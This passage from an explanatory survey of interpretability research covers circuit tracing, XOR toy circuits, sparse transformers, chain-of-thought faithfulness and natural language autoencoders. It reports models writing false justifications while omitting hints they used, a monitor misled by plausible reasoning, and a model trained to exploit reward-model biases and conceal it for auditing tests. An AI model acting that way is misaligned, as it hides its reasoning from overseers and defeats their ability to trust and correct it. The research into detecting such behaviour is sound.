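and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The researchers then group related features by hand.

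*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024 that newer models have since surpassed, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

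The researchers then tested this account in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so the change to "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

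Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information from one position to another. In a graph for completing the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly by directing attention. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs from open-weight models, which lets outside researchers check similar claims on other models.

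### Several circuits for one behaviour

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would single out one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes researchers' tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues investigated whether explanations are identifiable, using networks so small that they could list every candidate. One task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that they found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed a causal test on the same network. The number of valid explanations also grew dramatically with the size of the network.

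An invented network with two inputs, A and B, and four hidden neurons shows how this can happen:

h₁ = ReLU(A − B), h₂ = ReLU(B − A), h₃ = ReLU(A + B), h₄ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

It adds up ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄ and answers 1 if the sum is above 0.25.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
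| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the 16 possible subsets of the hidden neurons still compute XOR perfectly when we set the rest to zero. Two of these six fail if we remove any of their neurons. In the first, made of h₁ and h₂, one neuron detects "A without B" and the other "B without A". The second, made of h₃ and h₄, checks whether any input is on and cancels the answer if both are. The two circuits share no neurons, and neither is necessary, because the network still works if we delete either one.

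Even a single circuit has more than one reading. One could say that h₃ detects whether at least one input is on, or that it counts how many are on. With two on/off inputs, we can't tell these readings apart by testing the answers.

A stricter causal test doesn't single out one explanation. Researchers write down an algorithm, match its steps to neurons, replace one neuron's activation with its value on another input, and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both two-neuron circuits pass every such test when the other pair is switched off, although their algorithms differ.

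### Evidence from larger networks

A four-neuron example built to have two solutions doesn't show that real models have more than one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested pre-trained language models from three families on ordinary questions. It took the groups of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for the answers and tested every subset. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is more encouraging than the results from toy networks, but the study searched only within those preselected groups, so other circuits could exist elsewhere in the model.

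*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares circuits across 30 separately trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each network was trained to report whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A perfect score therefore doesn't determine the mechanism, even on the same task. These sizes depend partly on the 90% threshold, and a network's circuit could change size during further training while its accuracy stayed the same.

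It is less clear whether different circuits are different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits with different structures performed the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, researchers may have found several descriptions of one mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. That is a serious problem for a company that files a circuit with a regulator as evidence, because another competent analyst could have filed one that behaves differently.

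### Does it matter if there is more than one?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the model will do and let people change it. Engineers use simplified models of bridges without believing they are the only correct ones. If two circuits lead to the same predictions and repairs, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

Others want the true explanation of what the network is doing, not just a convenient summary. Someone investigating whether a model gave a false answer by mistake or on purpose would learn little from two circuits that reproduce the answer equally well but support opposite conclusions.

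The pragmatic view is stronger when people can test the predictions they care about. In the four-neuron network, an engineer who believed that h₁ and h₂ were the whole mechanism would expect deleting them to stop the network computing XOR. The network would still compute XOR, which would reveal the other circuit.

Relying on an explanation is harder to justify for inputs nobody has tested. Given A = 2 and B = 0, the same network outputs 1, as does the first circuit, but the second outputs 0. Given A = 3 and B = 2, the network outputs 0, which matches the second circuit but not the first. Neither explanation is reliable outside the four original inputs, even though both were perfect on them.

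The true explanation of this network includes both circuits. Large models may often work the same way, since Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated. So in some cases, researchers may find more than one explanation because they look for the smallest sufficient circuit in a network that does the same job in two ways.

### What the complexity results rule out

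Each added part doubles the number of possible circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* checks all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the full model has 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to check. Complexity theorists study whether a cleverer method could avoid most of this work.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied questions about a single yes-or-no decision. Below, "fast" means running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

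| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Can some k inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a fast method for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A #P-complete problem involves counting solutions and is probably harder. The table mostly supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain. One surprise is that finding the shortest reason for a decision is hard even for a decision tree.

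In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits among a model's neurons. One problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit, within a given limit on the number of neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For many such problems, even finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is intractable.

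A problem is intractable in this sense if every method becomes very slow on some cases, even if it is quick on most. The proofs use networks designed to encode known hard puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. People solve many large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because real scheduling problems have structure that programs can exploit. Barceló and colleagues accept that a worst-case analysis is a limitation and suggest looking for properties that make particular networks easier or harder to explain.

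Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that we know too little about trained networks to assume they are easy cases. For many of their questions, they also rule out fast methods that fail in only a few cases. But those cases are drawn from all possible networks, so the result doesn't establish how hard trained ones are. The theorems show that no general-purpose program is likely to find the smallest circuit quickly in every network, but some methods could still work well on real models.

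Adolfi and colleagues also found easier questions that are still useful. A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may include others that do nothing. To find one, a program can order the neurons, switch them off from one end, and use binary search to locate the point where the behaviour fails. With a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The search identifies one neuron that matters within that circuit, which may be enough for someone looking for a place to intervene.

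### Circuits with guarantees

Two studies from 2026 replace some of the usual trial and error with proofs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a program finds. They repeatedly delete a random share of the examples, run any existing search program on what is left, and count how often each part appears in the result. A part is in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and out if it is absent from more than τ. The method makes no decision about the rest. With high statistical confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same under any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

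r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the chance of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5.

On image classifiers and GPT-2 small, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer parts. Leaving out unstable parts removed some accidental features of the examples, such as a bird that appeared in photographs of crocodiles. But the guarantee covers only stability, so a search program that made the same mistake on every sample would still produce a stable but incorrect circuit.

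Hadad and colleagues prove something closer to correctness. They join a circuit and the full network into one larger network, then use software for verifying neural networks to show that

‖circuit's output − network's output‖ ≤ δ

for every input within a chosen distance of the examples, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. In their experiments on image classifiers, tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by ordinary sampling.

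They also prove several grades of minimality, because a circuit can be minimal in different senses. Suppose a circuit computes x₂ by XORing x₂ with two copies of x₁. The copies cancel out, so removing one breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Testing one part at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that all three inputs are needed. Even the strictest grade, the smallest possible size, doesn't guarantee uniqueness, since two circuits of that size may exist. The verified models are standard test networks for image recognition, far smaller than commercial language models.

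### Why a partial explanation cannot rule out a behaviour

To rule out a behaviour, researchers need an argument that covers inputs nobody has tried. They also have to account for everything the network computes, because even if a circuit they understand never produces the behaviour, the rest of the network might. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes this requirement as showing that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer".

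Circuit tracing falls well short of this requirement because of its error nodes, unexplained attention and pruned edges. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method misses computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion. The commenter doubts that anyone could meet the full requirement, since a model learns far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even a looser argument is hard to make in practice, the commenter adds, because networks compensate for damage and some attention heads suppress the answer that others promote.

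However, the argument doesn't require anyone to understand every part of the network. If a verifier proves that, over some region of inputs, the network outside the circuit can change the output by at most δ, and the circuit's own output stays more than δ away from the forbidden behaviour, then that behaviour is impossible in that region. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues have this form, but they cover only small regions around chosen images. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that covers all the prompts people might give it.

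### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another response is to train networks that leave less to explain. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the sparsest models have only about one non-zero weight in 1,000. After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights to zero. A zero weight carries no information, so researchers have only a few connections to trace for each neuron.

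The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while fixing everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and they passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal selects the matching mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the model, and the other 32 presumably serve other behaviours.

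The researchers also tested their understanding of a second circuit on new inputs. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, causing the model to treat a nested list as flat. The full model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a previously unseen failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing known answers, which many wrong explanations could also do.

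*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from selected circuits to individual weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights had explanations that passed two complementary checks, a far larger share than in ordinary models. These weights and the zeros, which need no explanation, make up a large fraction of all the weights. This is the most direct progress towards a complete explanation, but a weight can take part in many circuits, and the unexplained weights could still matter.

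Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and OpenAI's researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. The researchers have also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took a researcher about a day. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers, acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. The post argues that sparse models are worth studying anyway, because the patterns they reveal may recur in larger models.

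OpenAI's researchers have also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. To save computing power, they suggest training a sparse model and its bridges on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. The sparse model would be another imitation of the original, so researchers would have to show that it hadn't missed the computation they were looking for.

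## Explaining a model in words: written reasoning and translated activations

A circuit can take an expert a day to interpret, so an explanation in ordinary language would be far more convenient. Many current models already produce something like this, because their developers train them to write out their reasoning before they answer. Since May 2026, researchers have also had a tool that translates a model's activations into English. Both kinds of text are easy to read but may be false.

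### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described carrying the one. That explanation was plausible, since carrying the one is a correct way to add, but it wasn't faithful. The model had used a different method, and nobody would have doubted its explanation without looking at the activations.

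Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought, can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the text can hold intermediate results that the model uses later. But the text may leave out something that influenced the answer, or include steps that made no difference.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from two properties that are easier to check. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A model that had memorised an answer could write a legible proof with full coverage, but the proof would not be faithful, because the model would not have used it to reach the answer.

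### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding an influence of their own and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They can't compare the reasoning with a full account of the computation, because nobody has one.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
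3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

score = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models, since surpassed by newer ones, mentioned a hint when they had used it to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

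A larger test, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 12 reasoning models with public weights and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. Reading only the final answers would therefore have revealed the hint in roughly a third of cases, compared with about 88% if the reasoning was read too. These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they aren't good evidence that written reasoning has become more faithful, because the two studies tested different models and the results varied greatly between models and types of hint.

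The hint test can also be too strict. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C first and find a real argument for it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

The test is also too lenient in one respect, because it covers only influences that researchers thought to add. A model that mentions every hint could still omit other things that affected its answer.

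### Written reasoning as a way to monitor models

Companies use written reasoning to oversee AI agents, which can run code and take other actions with little supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability doesn't require written reasoning to be completely faithful. If an agent writes that it plans to delete a file it shouldn't touch, a monitor can stop it even if the text leaves out half of the agent's reasons.

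OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. But seeing the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulated security exercise in which AISI used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

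A plausible justification may have led the monitor to miss actions it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or a cause, so this result is weak evidence of how often reasoning misleads monitors in general.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the usefulness of written reasoning may depend on how companies currently train their models. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could move its reasoning away from the human writing it first learned from. Rewarding the reasoning for how it looks could make it less faithful. Even rewarding only the final answer for how it looks could affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both.

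### Whether newer models still need to write

If a model can't solve a problem without writing, its text must carry some of the computation. The text may reveal much less when the model doesn't need it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, therefore measures how well models perform without written reasoning. It also measures how far they can control what their reasoning contains.

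Wang and colleagues found that performance without written reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls after its initial training on text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The link makes sense because a model has to predict its training text without writing notes first, so better prediction favours computation inside the network. Some architectural changes had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

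OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It calls both of the study's measurements imperfect proxies, and neither directly measures whether a given piece of reasoning is faithful. Inc. Russia reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding detection, and that this control doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

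Other evidence supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which models with lower perplexity consistently perform better without written reasoning, and calls on all leading companies to publish this relationship for their models. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

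Cost partly explains the decline. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length could sometimes match a stronger model that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing, so a company answering millions of requests has a reason to choose the stronger one.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

If more of a model's reasoning stays in its activations, monitors will need a way to read them. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to compress an activation and then rebuild it, but the compressed version is a passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

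They start with three copies of the same language model. The target stays unchanged and supplies an activation h, the list of numbers at one position in a middle or late layer. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and calculates an estimate ĥ of the original activation:

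h → z → ĥ

Training tries to minimise the average error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, through small changes to its weights that reduce this error. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty also limits how far its writing drifts from its earlier style.

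Untrained copies can't do this. A language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as an input token, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many pieces of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, and they first trained both copies on these descriptions. At that stage the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

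### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true text

The loss rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, even false ones. One NLA described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. The false detail may still have helped the reconstructor, since texts about Korean records probably produce similar activations whether or not they name that chronicle.

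The two copies could also develop a private code. In early experiments without the initial descriptions, some NLAs began to write garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, because paraphrasing their descriptions, reordering the points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

Training improved reconstruction but didn't make false statements rarer. Deleting a true statement worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify which statements were false. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

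Readers can catch false statements about the input by checking the original text. For example, an NLA's output for a couplet about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the couplet. Readers can't check statements about the model's thinking this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a likely thought that the activation doesn't contain.

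Researchers can get some evidence by editing a description and seeing whether the target's behaviour changes. At the end of the couplet's first line, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference Δ to the original activation:

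h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

A second experiment makes it less plausible that the change simply made words like "mouse" more likely. A prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't add any numbers. This is modest evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear through Anthropic's public service.

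### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help people investigate a model by using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

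The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the odd habits came from the target's knowledge of these supposed biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and no access to the target's training data. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

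This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of ten would succeed (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten reports to believe.

The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but may have helped the NLAs. NLAs trained on a later layer named particular biases but not the motive behind them, so the choice of layer mattered. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the invented study. An auditor could copy a real model in the same way, but some of what the verbalizer writes may come from its own memory rather than from the activation.

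When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, an ordinary search worked well, so NLAs gave no benefit. When it could search all the training data, it looked mainly in the data from later stages, and NLAs raised its success rate. NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

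*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that NLAs fail as a way to understand or control models, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it reports. These are serious objections to relying on an NLA alone, but they matter less when researchers can check its explanations independently. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

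Reading one activation requires hundreds of tokens of output, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some of the information in an activation into words.

### Why two leading teams changed their priorities

NLAs can be useful without explaining how a network works, and two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards research of this kind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, networks compensated when researchers removed parts, and most techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length and use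 tools.

The team now chooses a practical goal and measures progress on a task that stands in for it, such as finding a motive that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the written reasoning. The team adopted this policy partly because it had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations but learned little about what they were useful for. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, these tests mostly disproved its expectation that classifiers built from a few dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data.

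Like Lamsiyah and colleagues, the team now sees sparse autoencoders mainly as a tool for finding things nobody thought to look for. It says its successes have produced useful but highly incomplete understanding. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have caused real incidents, including attacks on computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to them.

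Lindsey adds that the first concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations directly. Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Because the descriptions can be wrong, its researchers try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. They also consider NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

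### The case for still seeking full understanding

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that looking for practical benefits steers people away from important discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another answers that most progress comes from smaller steps. Famous breakthroughs are weak evidence for either side, because people remember the open-ended research that succeeded and forget most of the rest.

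In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, compares testing a model from outside to looking for a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture. Gao likens full understanding to using a debugger, which lets an engineer inspect software as it runs. This understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour, for example when a model could be behaving well because it is trustworthy or because it is plotting something.

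Gao's second argument is that future systems may differ greatly from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works, without knowing why, has no idea when it will break again.

DeepMind's team worries that researchers without practical tasks can easily fool themselves. Gao replies that ambitious work also has good tests. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see whether the model still performs well. No method yet passes the strictest tests, but Gao sees clear progress on weaker ones. The attention heads in the 2022 circuit for the Mary-and-John task had over 1,500 channels in all. Sparse models can perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these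 are new models built to be readable, so explaining them is not directly comparable to explaining an existing model.

DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious research might succeed and doesn't want it to stop, but thinks people should judge it by its results on practical tasks. The team wants research to produce useful results within about ten years and especially values work that would help within two to five, while one supporter of Gao's position considers an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Gao thinks better tests could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would teach researchers a lot about how to do the same for GPT-2.

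## Reported gains that shrink in a fair comparison

Until someone can fully explain large networks, people will judge them mainly by test scores. A higher score is evidence of progress only if the comparison was fair. When researchers in several fields retested old and new methods under the same conditions, much of the published improvement disappeared.

### What makes a comparison fair

Training sets a network's weights, but people choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A bad learning rate can make a good method look poor. Someone who tries a hundred settings for a new method and only one for the baseline may therefore see a gain even if the two methods are equally good.

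A fair comparison gives both methods the same data, computing budget and amount of tuning. Their hyperparameters may differ, because the best value for one method may work badly for the other. Researchers should choose hyperparameters using a validation set, which is data they keep separate from the training and test data. If they choose them using test scores, they partly fit the method to the test.

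A fair comparison also needs enough runs to tell a real gain from chance. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and order the examples. A program generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, often with different scores.

### Baselines that nobody had tuned

Recommender systems choose films, books or products that a user might like, and by the late 2010s neural networks dominated research on them. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers that proposed deep-learning recommenders at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They asked the authors for any missing code and data, but could reproduce the results of only seven.

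For those seven methods, the researchers repeated the original experiments and added simple baselines. One baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another finds the users most similar to a given user and recommends what those users liked. They tried 35 settings for each baseline that had any, and ran the neural methods with the settings their inventors had reported as best.

Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than a simple one. In one test, the researchers hid one item chosen by each user and checked whether it appeared among the system's top five suggestions. On data from the review site Epinions, a neural method called CMN succeeded for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items succeeded for 54%. CMN's inventors had not compared it with recommending the most popular items.

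Another method, SpectralCF, looked excellent on film ratings because of how its inventors divided the data. The popularity of films differed between their training and test portions far more than it would in a random division. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues divided the ratings at random, as the original paper had described, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the relevant films in its top 20. Recommending the most popular films found 18.5%, and the best simple baseline found 29.1%.

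The re-examination also treated the methods somewhat unequally, since the researchers tuned the baselines themselves but mostly kept the reported settings for the neural methods. That is reasonable when the data and code are the same, though more tuning might have helped some of the neural methods. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, similarly found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

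Later papers also reuse weak baselines from earlier ones. One of the seven methods, CVAE, consistently beat an older neural method called CDL, so the reported improvement over CDL was real. But in most cases, one of the simple baselines beat both.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found similar problems in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers. A program can then compare these lists to find pictures of the same bird or match two photographs of a face. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods.

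Some of those papers compared methods that used different networks. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 matched birds correctly 49% of the time and GoogleNet 41%. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the best test score reached during training. The older methods had low published scores partly because of poor implementations, and later papers copied those scores instead of running the methods again.

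Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on validation data, then trained each one ten times. These are some of their results, as the percentage of test images whose closest match was correct:

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
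| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

They describe the trend since 2006 as roughly flat. That is slightly too harsh, because on cars and products the newer methods beat the contrastive loss by about three or four points, well beyond the margin of error. But that 2006 method already provided most of the improvement over no metric learning.

Two earlier studies found much the same. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) reported that LSTMs, an old type of language network, outperformed more recent designs once retuned. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original.

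### Methods that nobody had compared

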